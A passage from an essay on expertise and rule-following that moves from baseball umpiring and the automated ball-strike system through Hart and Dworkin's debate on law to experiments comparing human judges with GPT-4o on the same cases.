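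García-Carpintero thinks that constitutive rules, the rules that define a game, fix what counts as playing it correctly, so someone who breaks them can still be playing. The baseball pitcher Gaylord Perry is in the Hall of Fame, although most people accept that he spent his career throwing illegal spitballs, which swerve because the pitcher has put something on the ball. Nobody concludes that Perry and his teammates were playing some other game. Under American chess rules, an illegal move discovered more than ten moves later stands and the game goes on, but the move was still illegal. Likewise, an umpire who misapplies a rule of baseball has still made a ruling in baseball.

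### The player's skill

Every beginner at chess knows how the pieces move. Strong players are better at choosing moves that lead to a win, and their opponents test that skill. One win proves little, since a player can blunder and still win, but a long record against good opponents is hard to fake. So hardly anyone disputes that machines are now better than people at chess and Go. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one in 2016.

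In the second of those games, AlphaGo's 37th move was so unusual that hardly any professional would have considered it, and some commentators thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move. Strimling and colleagues scored judgments about manners by their distance from the average human answer, and the move would have scored badly on a test like that. Go has a better check, because its rules determine the winner regardless of what anyone thinks of the moves.

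Human experts can learn from a player they have no hope of beating. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched the network's internal activity for patterns that corresponded to ideas about how to play, and kept only ideas that seemed new compared with human games and that another program could learn from examples. Four top grandmasters tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated these ideas, then saw AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better at the end than at the beginning, but the sample was very small, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with such puzzles. The grandmasters were given no explanation in words, so they had to work out the purpose of AlphaZero's moves for themselves.

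Chess and Go engines are experts on how to win, but winning is not always what a player cares about most. A father teaching his six-year-old daughter to play probably shouldn't make the strongest move every time. Within the game, though, the aim is settled, whereas it is far from obvious that morality has an aim comparable to winning.

Officials need a different skill from players, so a great hitter may be a bad umpire. The test of an umpire is whether they apply the rules correctly, since they aren't supposed to care which side wins. This is usually easy in chess, where any careful observer can see whether a move was legal, but hard in baseball.

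### Final rulings and scorer's discretion

In baseball, a pitcher throws the ball over home plate, which is 17 inches wide, and a batter standing beside it tries to hit the ball. If the batter doesn't swing, the umpire behind the plate decides whether the ball passed through the strike zone, an area over the plate that runs roughly from the batter's knees to his chest. A pitch through the zone is a strike, and three strikes put the batter out. A pitch outside it is a "ball", and four balls allow him to walk to first base. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Let ’em Play* points out that a ball is not a penalty, because the pitcher hasn't broken a rule. The rules just attach that consequence to such a pitch.

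Someone has to have the final say on disputed calls, or the game would never end. In June 2010 Armando Galarraga of the Detroit Tigers was one out away from a perfect game, in which no batter reaches first base. The next batter hit a ground ball, and Galarraga ran to first base and caught the throw before the runner arrived. The umpire, Jim Joyce, called the runner safe. After the game Joyce watched the replay, saw his mistake and apologised. The commissioner of baseball let the call stand, so the record books show that Galarraga gave up a hit. The ruling was final, though everyone, including Joyce, agrees that it was mistaken.

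In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart explained how a ruling can be final and still be mistaken. He describes a game that at first has no official scorer. The players apply the scoring rule themselves and usually agree, but some disputes drag on, so they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. The score is then whatever the scorer says it is, but only in the sense that nobody can overrule him. The original scoring rule still applies, and he has a duty to follow it as well as he can. A player who calls out the score is applying that same rule without official standing, not predicting what the scorer will say.

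Hart described a possible game called "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer chooses. He thought it might be amusing if the scorer was fairly consistent, but it would be a different game from one with a scoring rule. The scorer could never make a mistake, so nobody could be an expert scorer. Hart also recognised that if the scorer in an ordinary game ignored the rule often enough, the players would either stop accepting the rulings or end up playing something else. There is probably no exact point at which this happens.

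Tallarita's *Calling Balls and Strikes* repeats a baseball story about three umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, and the second calls them as they are. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." On Hart's account, the third umpire is right that a pitch has no official effect until he rules on it, but he can still call it wrong, as Joyce did with the runner at first base.

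Hart's critic Ronald Dworkin noticed that people who say an official has "discretion" may mean that the official has to use judgment, that nobody can review the official's decision, or that no standard binds the official at all. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* (Shiner, 2011) discusses Dworkin's example of a boxing referee who must award the round to the more aggressive fighter. The referee needs judgment and may well have the last word, but he still makes a mistake if he gives the round to a man who spent it backing away. An umpire behind the plate is in the same position, but a judge in court may not always be, because legal rules have gaps.

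### The zone in the rulebook

The rulebook wording that Tallarita examines defines the top of the strike zone as the midpoint between the top of the batter's shoulders and the top of his trousers, and the bottom as the hollow beneath his kneecap. The umpire judges these heights from the batter's stance as he prepares to swing, so a crouch shrinks the zone. Rickey Henderson, one of the best players of the 1980s, crouched so low that pitchers had very little to aim at. A pitch is a strike if any part of the ball passes through any part of the zone. The zone is a solid block, because home plate is as deep as it is wide. A curving pitch can therefore miss the front of the block, catch a back corner and still be a strike. Tallarita points out that the rulebook's own diagram shows only a flat rectangle, which leaves such pitches out.

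All this happens in less than half a second, and umpires are remarkably good at judging it. According to FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update*, major-league umpires got 92.83% of their ball and strike calls right in 2025, a record. Nearly all their mistakes came on close pitches. When the ball passed within about its own width of the zone's edge, on either side, they were right 82.2% of the time. On all other pitches they were right 99.73% of the time, so that a really bad call came about once in four games. Altogether they missed about 10.9 calls a game. (Another source, UmpScorecards, puts their accuracy at roughly 94%, according to *Looking ahead to MLB's new Ball-Strike Challenge System* (2026).)

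Umpires' calls have also changed with the way the league grades them. Until 2025 the league did not hold a call against an umpire if it was wrong by less than two inches. Tallarita reports that a new labour agreement cut this allowance to three-quarters of an inch. Players soon complained that the zone had shrunk. Umpires now called a ball when in doubt, and FanGraphs found that they had become more accurate on pitches outside the zone, especially just above it, while their accuracy on pitches inside it had fallen by 1.7 percentage points.

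### The zone in the machine

In 2026 Major League Baseball introduced the Automated Ball-Strike Challenge System (ABS). A human umpire still calls every pitch, but the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge a call by tapping his cap or helmet immediately afterward. Twelve cameras around the field track the ball, and within about 15 seconds the scoreboard shows whether it touched the strike zone. Each team begins with two challenges and loses one only when the umpire was right.

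The cameras can track a ball very precisely, but they need an equally precise zone to compare it with. MLB (2025) defined one as a flat, upright rectangle over the middle of home plate, 17 inches wide. Its bottom edge is at 27% of the batter's height and its top edge at 53.5%. For a batter six feet tall, or 72 inches, the calculation is:

- bottom: 0.27 × 72 = 19.4 inches above the ground
- top: 0.535 × 72 = 38.5 inches above the ground

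His zone is therefore about 19 inches tall and 17 inches wide. A pitch is a strike if any part of the ball touches this rectangle, and because a baseball is almost three inches across, its centre can pass nearly an inch and a half outside the edge. *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* (2026), the league's guide for fans, also gives the highest and lowest points of the zone that umpires had been calling.

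| | Rulebook | Umpires in practice | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Solid block over the plate | Rounded at the corners | Flat rectangle at mid-plate |
| Depends on | Batter's stance | Umpire's judgment | Batter's height |
| Top, six-foot batter | Varies with stance | Up to 40.0 inches | 38.5 inches |
| Bottom, six-foot batter | Varies with stance | Down to 17.4 inches | 19.4 inches |

The system's designers tested different strike zones rather than simply copying the rulebook. They first tried a three-dimensional zone, but it gave inconsistent calls on curving pitches that nicked its edges. They also tried a flat zone at the front of the plate. Slow curveballs fall steeply, and some that clipped this zone and then landed in the dirt were called strikes, "even though no one who watches baseball would agree", in the words of the league's guide. A pitch that drops one inch for every six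 it travels forward is 1.4 inches lower by the middle of the plate, 8.5 inches further back, which can be enough to take it out of the zone. Moving the flat zone to the middle brought the results much closer to the way umpires had always called the zone.

So the designers used human judgment to choose the machine's rule. Until they did, even a perfectly accurate measurement of the ball's path could produce a call that everyone in the stadium thought absurd. Experienced umpires had known not to call those curveballs strikes, though the printed definition, read literally, includes some of them.

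Defining the strike zone by height instead of stance changed the game slightly. A batter can no longer shrink his zone by crouching, so Henderson's crouch would have gained him nothing on a challenge. A shorter official height does give a batter a smaller zone, so independent testers measure every player standing straight and without cleats. A research institute checks the results with a separate analysis to prevent cheating.

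Baseball leaves such questions to its Joint Competition Committee, which approved the system in September 2025. The committee consists of six owners, who hold a majority, four active players and one umpire. Austin Slater, one of the players, said that three of the four players and all six management representatives voted in favour, according to The Journal's *MLB will use robot umpires in 2026*. In Rawls's terms the committee was acting as legislator, and no amount of skill at judging pitches could have settled which zone to adopt. Some facts did bear on the choice. Minor-league trials, for example, had shown that games dragged and had more walks when the machine called every pitch. But somebody still had to decide how much a brisk game matters, or whether a batter should gain from crouching.

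### What the first season showed

Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026) reports that players made 10,557 challenges during the 2026 season, about 4.35 per game, and that 5,686 of them (54%) succeeded. This rate covers only challenged calls, so it doesn't show that umpires get more than half of all their calls wrong.

The success rate of challenges doesn't show how often umpires are wrong overall, because players challenge only the calls they think are wrong. According to FanGraphs, an umpire called about 152 pitches a game in 2025 and missed about 11 of them. If players had picked calls at random, only about 7% of challenges would have succeeded. The limit on failed challenges gives players another reason to choose carefully, and in the 2025 spring trial they challenged just 2.6% of called pitches. They won 60% of challenges in the first three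 innings but only 43% in the seventh and eighth. Players may have been more willing to gamble by then, which is a more plausible explanation than umpires improving during the game.

The success rate therefore measures the players' judgment as much as the umpires'. Catchers, who squat right behind the plate, won 59% of their challenges, batters won 49%, and pitchers, who stand more than sixty feet away, won 40%. Some teams had told their pitchers before the season not to challenge at all. J.T. Realmuto of Philadelphia won 81%, the best rate among catchers with at least 75 challenges. People can now see from the record how well players can tell when the umpire is wrong, which they could previously only guess.

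Comparing the figures for 2025 and 2026 also requires care, because the league's statistics site uses a different strike zone for each year. Its zone for games up to 2025 is at the front of the plate and depends on the batter's stance, whereas from 2026 it is at the middle and depends on his height (Baseball Savant, 2026). A low pitch that was a strike under the 2025 definition might be a ball under the new one. Some of the umpires whom players corrected in 2026 may have been accurately applying a zone that the league had just replaced.

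The machine also makes mistakes. Passan (2026), in *MLB 2026*, reports that the league puts its margin of error at about a sixth of an inch. In the first 47 games, a dozen challenges concerned pitches within that distance of the edge, so a second measurement of the same pitch might have changed the result. The league treats the machine's answer as final anyway, so Hart's distinction applies to the cameras as well as to Joyce. The ball either touched the rectangle or it didn't, and on a very close pitch the scoreboard may be wrong.

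### Whether a perfect umpire would change the game

Tallarita, a law professor, doubts that an umpire's job was ever just to detect whether a ball had crossed a line. He wrote about baseball because John Roberts, now Chief Justice of the United States, had said that a judge's job is to call balls and strikes. Most of Roberts's critics replied that judging is much less mechanical than umpiring, but Tallarita argues that umpiring isn't mechanical either.

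Tallarita's evidence is that umpires have often departed from the written zone for good reasons. In the 1960s pitchers dominated the game so much that it became dull. The league lowered the top of the zone from the shoulders to the armpits, and during the 1970s umpires lowered it further without any change in the rules. Umpires of children's games call a much taller zone for younger players, since otherwise there would be too few strikeouts and the game would take too long. Umpires have also widened the zone to speed up a slow game. He thinks these habits reflect shared principles about how people ought to play baseball, for example that neither pitchers nor batters should have too great an advantage. On this view, an umpire who understands the principles is better than one who knows only the definition.

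The biologist Stephen Jay Gould wrote an essay about the last pitch of Don Larsen's perfect game in the 1956 World Series. The batter, Dale Mitchell, let it go by, and the umpire called it strike three, though it probably missed the zone. Gould defended the call because he thought a batter with two strikes and a perfect game at stake should not leave a close pitch to the umpire. Under the automated ball-strike (ABS) challenge system, Mitchell could have tapped his helmet to challenge the call and would have had a good chance of staying at the plate.

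Gould's argument is appealing, but it is unfair to Mitchell, who had a right to rely on the rule. A similar dispute arose in tennis at the 2009 US Open, when a line judge called a foot fault on Serena Williams while she was two points from losing her semi-final. Some of her defenders said that nobody should call a foot fault at such a moment, whether or not her foot had touched the line. The philosopher Connie Rosati describes the dispute in the online journal Jotwell, where she reviews an article by the legal scholar Mitchell Berman. Berman took the defenders' view seriously enough to ask whether officials should enforce some rules less strictly near the end of a close match. If they should, an official needs to know what the rule is for and what is at stake, so a camera that tracks feet would not be enough.

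Some evidence counts against Tallarita's picture. FanGraphs found that between 2008 and 2025 umpires' accuracy rose by 13 percentage points on pitches inside the zone and by seven on pitches outside it. If umpires had mostly departed from the rulebook on principle, it would be strange for so many of those departures to disappear once the league could measure every pitch. Much of what looked like interpretation was probably ordinary error. Tallarita could reply that umpires were only doing what their employer now rewarded, so the change is not evidence of what is good for baseball. That is a fair reply for umpires who adjust the zone for twelve-year-olds, but less convincing for those who missed a fastball at the knees.

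Tallarita also argues that full automation would turn baseball into a different game. Hart said the same about scorer's discretion because no ruling in it can be wrong, whereas Tallarita's concern is that correct rulings would no longer require anyone's judgment. Hart's claim is much stronger, because a game with no scoring rule gives players nothing to aim at. Pitchers facing a machine would still have a zone to hit, and players have kept calling the game baseball through many changes to its rules. With full automation, players would lose the contest over the umpire's judgment, including framing, in which the catcher receives a close pitch so smoothly that it looks like a strike.

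Many players would miss that contest. In a 2023 survey of players and coaches at the highest level of the minor leagues, 60% preferred the challenge system, 24% preferred to leave every call to the umpire and 16% wanted the machine to call every pitch. But 69% of fans surveyed at the 2025 spring trial wanted full automation. The cameras would be equally accurate under either system. For now, players challenge only about 3% of umpires' calls, and the umpire's judgment settles the rest.

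## Law made by social practice, and what a good lawyer knows

Baseball's committee could replace the strike zone because baseball has rules about who may change its rules. Legal systems have such rules too, along with courts that settle disputes and police who enforce the courts' decisions. People can't opt out of the criminal law where they live the way they can opt out of baseball. Even so, many legal philosophers think that law, like baseball, exists only because people act and think in certain ways.

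Legal positivism is the view that what the law is depends on social facts, such as what a parliament enacted or a court decided, and not on the law's merit. A cruel statute can be valid law. An excellent proposal is not law until somebody with the power to enact it does so. Positivists can still condemn a law and urge people to break it. Murphy (2014), in *What Makes Law*, points out that everyone thinks social facts help determine the content of the law. The dispute is over whether moral considerations also help determine it.

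### From threats to rules

The nineteenth-century legal philosopher John Austin thought that laws were orders backed by threats, issued by a sovereign whom most people habitually obey. Hart objected that this makes law too much like a gunman's demand for a man's wallet. The man may have no sensible choice, but he has no *obligation* to hand it over. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart adds that a legal duty isn't a likelihood of punishment, since a conscript who has bribed the police and runs no risk of punishment still has a duty to report for service.

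Hart thought that the missing element was a rule that people accept. Someone who watches a busy street can learn to predict that traffic will stop when the light turns red, much as they might predict rain from clouds. The drivers themselves treat the red light as a reason to stop and to criticise anyone who doesn't. Hart called this attitude the internal point of view. It need not involve moral approval, since chess players have the same attitude to the rule for how the queen moves.

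Primary rules tell people what they must or must not do. Hart imagined a small community with only primary rules, and said they would resemble our rules of etiquette. If two members disagreed about whether some rule existed, they would have nowhere to look it up. Nobody could change a rule on purpose, and a quarrel over whether someone had broken one might never end.

A legal system solves these problems with secondary rules, which are rules about the primary ones. Rules of change let a legislature make and repeal laws, and let private people change their own legal position by signing a contract or making a will. Rules of adjudication give courts the power to decide whether someone has broken the law. Hart treats the rule of recognition as the most important. It supplies the tests for whether something is law.

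Hart illustrates it in *The Foundations of a Legal System*, the next chapter, by asking whether a by-law of Oxfordshire County Council is valid. It is valid because the council made it under powers conferred by a minister's order. The order is valid because a statute allowed the minister to make it, and the statute is valid under the rule that what the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. No further rule makes that rule valid, and British courts and officials simply use it. He thought it misleading to say that they *assume* its validity, which would be like saying that people can only assume the accuracy of the metre bar in Paris, then the final test of all measurement in metres.

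For a legal system to exist, most people must generally obey its valid laws, but they may do so out of fear or habit. Officials must also accept the rule of recognition as a shared standard and criticise colleagues who depart from it. If some judges followed Acts of Parliament while others did as they pleased, and nobody minded, there would no longer be a single legal system. Hart thought that a society in which only officials took the internal point of view would still have law, though he admitted that it might be "deplorably sheeplike" and that the sheep might end in the slaughter-house.

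### How a whole town can be wrong

Hart suspected that many citizens, perhaps most, have no general idea of how their legal system identifies its laws. This allows large numbers of people to be wrong about the law together. Suppose everyone in a town, including the mayor, believes that a by-law forbids ball games on the green, and they have obeyed it for fifty years. A lawyer then looks up the statute and finds that the council never had the power to make such a by-law. The whole town was wrong about its law in a way that it could not have been wrong about its manners.

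The opposite mistake is possible too. An old by-law that everyone has forgotten may still be valid, since in Hart's account a rule can be valid "even if it is generally disregarded". (Some legal systems have a further rule that laws lapse after long disuse.)

Officials can't all have been wrong all along about the rule of recognition, because it exists only as a practice among them. If British judges gradually stopped treating Acts of Parliament as law, and other officials went along with them, they would have changed the legal system, whether or not they were right to do so. So law ultimately depends on a shared practice, as etiquette does, but that practice can have consequences that surprise everyone, as the rules of chess can.

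Legal claims can be true relative to a system that has disappeared. Hart mentions the White Russian exile who kept claiming property under the inheritance law of the Tsars. The exile may have understood that law correctly, and some scholars are experts on Roman law. Their knowledge doesn't give anyone a reason to obey either system.

### Whether a practice can tell anyone what to do

This raises an old objection to Hart, that facts about what people do and think can't produce an "ought". Pomona College's *Hart's positivism*, a set of teaching notes, points out that people can think they have an obligation when they don't. If judges merely behave as though they must follow Parliament, it is hard to see how that binds anyone to obey its laws.

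The objection is usually to Hart's practice theory of rules. As Kaplan (2021) states it in *In Defense of Hart's Supposedly Refuted Theory of Rules*, a group has a rule requiring an action if enough members regularly do it and enough of them take the internal point of view towards doing it. Dworkin objected that a vegetarian in a society of meat-eaters can sensibly say that a rule forbids killing animals for food, although nobody there practises it. But the vegetarian is talking about morality, and Hart needed only an account of the rules that societies make. An error theorist would add that the vegetarian's claim makes sense but is false.

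In *Practice and Theory in The Concept of Law*, Adams (2021) doubts that Hart held the practice theory, partly because Hart separated a law's validity from whether people follow it. The forgotten by-law supports that separation, since it is a rule without a practice. At most, the theory explains the rule of recognition, on which the validity of the other rules depends.

A further objection comes from baseball. When a weak hitter is at bat, fielders usually move closer, and players and fans criticise those who don't. Both of Kaplan's conditions seem to hold, yet nothing in the rulebook requires fielders to move in. Kaplan answers that there is such a rule, but it belongs to popular defensive strategy, not to baseball. It is meant to sum up what fielders have good reason to do, so it can be bad advice and still be the rule. Kaplan compares it to the folk rule about drinking eight glasses of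 water a day, which exists even though most people don't need that much. The three-strikes rule isn't meant to sum up such reasons, so it can't be mistaken in the same way.

Kaplan in effect answers the main objection by saying that law as such is only a formal standard. A formal standard needs only rules, which make some acts forbidden and not just unusual, and a social practice can create rules. If law were an authoritative standard, Hart's account would face a serious problem, because no description of official habits could guarantee that everyone always has a reason to give the law some weight.

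In *Attitude and Social Rules, or Why It's Okay to Slurp Your Soup*, also from 2021, Kaplan says much the same about table manners. Particular laws can still deserve great weight, but for reasons beyond their being law. The law against driving on the wrong side of the road, for example, matters because people who break it get killed.

Kaplan admits that this doesn't refute philosophers who think law is connected with morality by its nature. Dworkin became one of them. Dyzenhaus (2022), in *Dworkin and Unjust Law*, describes Dworkin's proposal to replace the picture of law and morality as two systems with a "one-system picture", in which legal rights are a special branch of political rights. So Kaplan has shown that Hart's account is coherent, but not that it is true. An error theorist has a further reason to like Hart's account, because it allows facts about the law without any moral facts.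 But the error theorist can't use the moral principles that Kaplan also relies on, and so has to explain the weight of particular laws by what people want, such as staying alive or staying out of prison.

### What the lawyer can do

If Hart is right, a legal expert must first know where to find the law. The lawyer in the imaginary town was the only person who had read the statute. The expert must also know how sources of law rank, because they sometimes conflict. In England an Act of Parliament overrides a custom or an earlier court decision, and in the United States the Constitution overrides an Act of Congress. Someone could quote a judgment perfectly and still be wrong about the law because a later statute had replaced the rule in that judgment.

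Earlier court decisions, called precedents, are harder to use than statutes, because a decision is an example with no stated scope. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, Hart compares following a precedent to learning from a father who takes off his hat in church and tells his son to behave the same way. The boy has to work out whether it matters which hand he uses, and whether he may put the hat back on before leaving. He relies on his general sense of why people take off their hats in church.

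Lawyers face the same problem with *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the British case of a woman who said she had found a decomposed snail in her ginger beer. The House of Lords held that a manufacturer could owe a duty of care to a consumer who had bought nothing from it directly. A few years later, Richard Grant caught dermatitis from woollen underpants that contained too much of a chemical. The manufacturer's lawyers tried to distinguish the earlier case, that is, to argue that it did not apply because its facts were different. They said the ginger beer had come in a sealed bottle, whereas a shopkeeper could have opened the packets of underpants. The court replied that a seal was not essential, because the underpants had reached Grant with the same defect they had when they left the factory. Much of a good lawyer's skill is knowing which differences a court ought to treat as irrelevant. Shiner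 notes that courts can also narrow or widen a precedent by changing which of its facts count, and that this may leave later judges with either more freedom or less.

Clients usually want a forecast as well. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes told an audience of lawyers and law students that people pay lawyers because courts can call on the whole power of the state. As First Things' *What Is Law?* recounts, he thought people want to know when they risk coming up against that power. Forecasting requires knowing the courts as well as the law. A lawyer may tell a client that her case is sound but that she will probably lose because the judge dislikes claims like hers.

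Hart argued that stating the law differs from predicting rulings, because a judge who says that a statute is valid is giving a reason for the decision, not predicting it. A final ruling can be mistaken, so a verdict can show that a lawyer forecast the ruling correctly without showing that the lawyer read the law correctly. That reading has to be checked through argument, appeals and the judgment of other lawyers, who may all have learned the same mistake.

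### No vehicles in the park

Hart's best-known example of interpreting a rule is a ban on vehicles in a park. According to Schauer (2008), it first appeared in 1958 in the *Harvard Law Review*, where Hart distinguished a rule's core of clear cases from a "penumbra" of doubtful ones. A man who drives his car across the park to save five minutes falls in the core. A car is a vehicle if anything is. General words would be useless if people did not agree about cases like this.

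Suppose a woman rides an electric scooter through the park. The scooter has wheels and a motor and carries her, but it is light, quiet and not much faster than a bicycle. (Hart's example was a child's electric toy car.) Ordinary English doesn't settle whether it is a vehicle. Rules of interpretation may help, but they use general words too, so they raise the same kind of question.

A judge can't settle whether a ban on vehicles in the park covers electric scooters by asking what the council wanted. The council decided that peace in the park mattered more than the convenience of motorists, but it did not compare peace with the pleasure of people on scooters, because nobody had thought of them. Hart argued that legislators can't foresee every case and so haven't fully decided what they are aiming at. He called this feature of rules open texture. The judge must decide whether a scooter is enough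 like a car in the respects that matter, and someone else could reasonably decide the other way.

A lawyer might discover that British road traffic law has treated electric scooters as motor vehicles. That is a useful argument but does not settle the question, because a definition that suits road regulation may not suit a park. Hart mocked the idea that a word must mean the same thing in every rule, calling it the jurists' "heaven of concepts".

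An ambulance that drives in to reach someone with a heart attack is plainly a vehicle, so the doubt here is about the rule, not the word. Hart used the word formalism for the habit of fixing a rule's meaning in advance and applying it whatever the consequences, and a judge who fined the ambulance driver would be a good example. But a good lawyer would first look for other relevant law, such as an exemption for emergency vehicles or a general defence of necessity. If there is one, the case is easy, though someone who knew only the park's by-law would get it wrong. If there isn't, the court has to decide whether to recognise an unwritten exception. Hart thought a rule could have exceptions nobody had listed and still be a rule.

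The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in the 1958 exchange, asked whether the ban would cover a working military truck that local patriots wanted to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. He went further and concluded that nobody can apply even a clear word without asking what the rule is for. He was probably right that the purpose always matters, but nobody doubts that the ban applies when a man takes a short cut through the park in his car.

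### When the sources run out

If the woman on the scooter goes to court, one side has to win. Hart held that in such a case the law doesn't dictate a decision, so the judge must use discretion and make new law. In his *Postscript*, published in 1994 with the second edition of the book, he stressed how limited this power is. Judges can deal only with the case before them and can't introduce large reforms. They must give general reasons, and they usually argue by analogy with existing law. But analogies often support opposite decisions. The judge then has to choose as a conscientious legislator would, relying on personal beliefs and values. Another judge may choose differently without making a legal mistake.

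This is far from the game of scorer's discretion, in which no ruling can be wrong, because a judge who allowed ordinary cars into the park would have misapplied the law. Dworkin thought positivists still had to think of the judge in a hard case as like a sergeant whose lieutenant tells him to pick any five men for a patrol. Shiner replies that a court deciding a new point is never as free as that sergeant, because it must respect its own earlier decisions, though they may not settle the matter.

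Dworkin denied that judges make new law in hard cases. He pointed out that lawyers and judges argue even the hardest cases as though there were an answer to find. He also thought it undemocratic for unelected judges to legislate, and unfair for a court to invent a rule and apply it to something a person has already done. Hart answered that many eminent judges, including Holmes, had admitted in their more reflective moments that they made law. On democracy, he replied that parliaments also delegate limited lawmaking powers to ministers, and can usually reverse a court's ruling. On unfairness, he replied that nobody could have relied on settled law where there wasn't any. This last reply is a good one in the scooter case, but less comforting when the court's decision sends someone to prison.

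Dworkin's favourite example was *Riggs v. Palmer*, which New York's highest court decided in 1889. Elmer Palmer knew that his grandfather's will left him most of the estate, and he poisoned his grandfather, apparently to stop him from changing the will. It met all the requirements of New York's statutes, which had no provision about heirs who commit murder. The court refused to let Elmer inherit, relying on the principle that people may not profit from their own wrongs. Judge Gray dissented, arguing that the will was valid and that the criminal law had already set Elmer's punishment.

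On Dworkin's view, the court in such a case looks for the principles that fit the settled law and also give it the best moral justification. Earlier law supported the principle about wrongdoers. For example, a court had already decided that a man who murders someone to collect on a life insurance policy can't claim the money. But the law doesn't always follow this principle, since a squatter who occupies land for long enough may come to own it. A judge therefore has to ask which reading of the law on wills, Gray's or the majority's, makes better moral sense of the legal system as a whole. Doing this for the entire law would take a judge of superhuman ability, whom Dworkin called Hercules, but Dworkin thought that ordinary judges do a modest version of it. He concluded that nearly every legal question has a right answer, and that the court had discovered that Elmer never had a right to the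 estate.

Hart conceded that he had said too little about principles, but he thought the principle in *Riggs* was law for the ordinary positivist reason that courts had been invoking it for years. The sources of law often don't rank conflicting principles, and Hart thought that the judge then has to choose. *Riggs* therefore doesn't favor either theory, because each can explain why Elmer lost. The theories differ over whether the case had one correct legal answer or the law left the court a choice.

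Hart's more damaging objection was about wicked legal systems. If the settled law supports slavery, the principles that best fit and justify it will only be the least evil ones available, and they justify nothing. Dworkin came to accept that such a system might be law only in a thinner sense, in which people can identify its rules without finding any moral justification for them, and this concedes much of Hart's position.

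### Where legal skill ends

On Hart's view, a lawyer's expertise doesn't extend to how judges should use their discretion. A good lawyer can say that the car is banned, that a particular exemption covers the ambulance, and that the law doesn't yet settle whether the scooter is allowed. Recognizing such a gap also takes expertise, since a beginner may see one where a little-known statute gives the answer. The lawyer can also say which analogies a court will take seriously. But the lawyer has no more authority than any other thoughtful person on whether parks ought to admit scooters.

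On Dworkin's view, legal expertise includes moral judgment. A lawyer who knew every statute and precedent but had no sense of justice would get the law itself wrong in hard cases. In *The Third Theory of Law*, Mackie placed Dworkin's theory between positivism and the natural law tradition, which ties law to morality. He saw it as a plea for judges to handle their materials in a more speculative and enterprising way, and thought that, like natural law, it gives judges' consciences a part to play.

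If there are no moral truths, as error theorists hold, then no set of principles provides the best moral justification of anything, and Dworkin's test has no correct result. The problem extends beyond hard cases because, as Hart reads Dworkin, every statement about what the law is involves a moral judgment. An error theorist who accepted that theory would have to doubt that the speed limit on a given road is 30 miles an hour. Dworkin could reply that since the speed limit plainly is 30, there must be moral truths. But Hart can explain the speed limit by what officials enacted and accept, so it gives little support to moral truths.

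The error theorist might instead reinterpret the test, so that a lawyer applying it looks for the principles that best justify the law according to the moral code the community accepts. Which principles those are is a question of fact, and some people would be better than others at answering it. But Dworkin was asking what is right, not what people think is right, and a community often has no agreed view on the cases that reach its highest courts.

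Hart accepted that a legal system's tests for valid law could include moral principles, such as the United States Constitution's ban on "cruel and unusual punishments". He left open whether such provisions bring moral truths into the law or only direct judges to make law in accordance with morality, because the answer depends on whether there are any moral truths. An error theorist will take the second view. On that view, a judge who asks whether a punishment is cruel may be following precedent or public opinion, or making new law, but can't be discovering a moral fact.

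Hart and Dworkin would also assess judges differently. If one judge fines the woman on the scooter and another lets her go, Hart would say that both may be excellent lawyers, while Dworkin would say that at least one has made a mistake. Giving judges and AI models the same hard cases will show how often they agree, but deciding which answers are right requires one of these theories.

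## Human and AI judges deciding the same cases

A real case usually goes to one judge or one panel, so nobody finds out how other judges would have decided it. To get around this, researchers can write several versions of one case and give each judge one of them. Any difference between the groups of judges in how they decide then comes from chance or from the details the researchers changed. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, of the University of Chicago Law School, gave AI models the cases from two such experiments.

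### A war-crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international war-crimes tribunal. The case was real, but the researchers wrote the briefs, which focused on one easily understood point of law. They varied whether the trial court's decision agreed with a precedent and, in legally irrelevant ways, how sympathetic the defendant was. Judges who simply applied the law would be influenced by the precedent but not by the defendant's personal qualities.

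Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy for the defendant did not, which was roughly the opposite of how the 31 judges had decided. Law students who had earlier taken part in the same experiment had responded much as the model did. Posner and Saran tried rewording their instructions to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, without success. They concluded that it was "a formalist judge, not a human judge", meaning that it decided by the legal materials alone. This need not be the fault that Hart called formalism.

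This experiment measured what influenced the decisions, not whether they were correct. It had only 31 judges, about eight for each of its four versions, so a few judges deciding differently could have changed the results. Spamann and Klöhn described the precedent as weak, so a judge who gave it little weight may have been reading the law well, and the model's strong response to it isn't clearly better.

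### An accident in Kansas or Nebraska

In the second experiment, the researchers could mark answers right or wrong. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a fictitious lawsuit over a car accident. Its eight versions varied whether the judge sat in Wyoming or South Dakota, whether the accident happened in Kansas or Nebraska, and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

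The judges had to decide which state's law governed the accident. Wyoming has kept the traditional rule, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota uses the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, a standard that leaves more to the judge. The choice affected how much money the plaintiff would get, because the law sometimes seemed to cap damages.

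Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges' decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did. In a summary that Lutzi (2023) posted on a law blog, they added that judges showed some bias towards the plaintiff under both tests. Judges who were supposed to use South Dakota's test also tended to give the answer the traditional rule would have given. In an earlier version of the paper, from 2021, they reported that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap.

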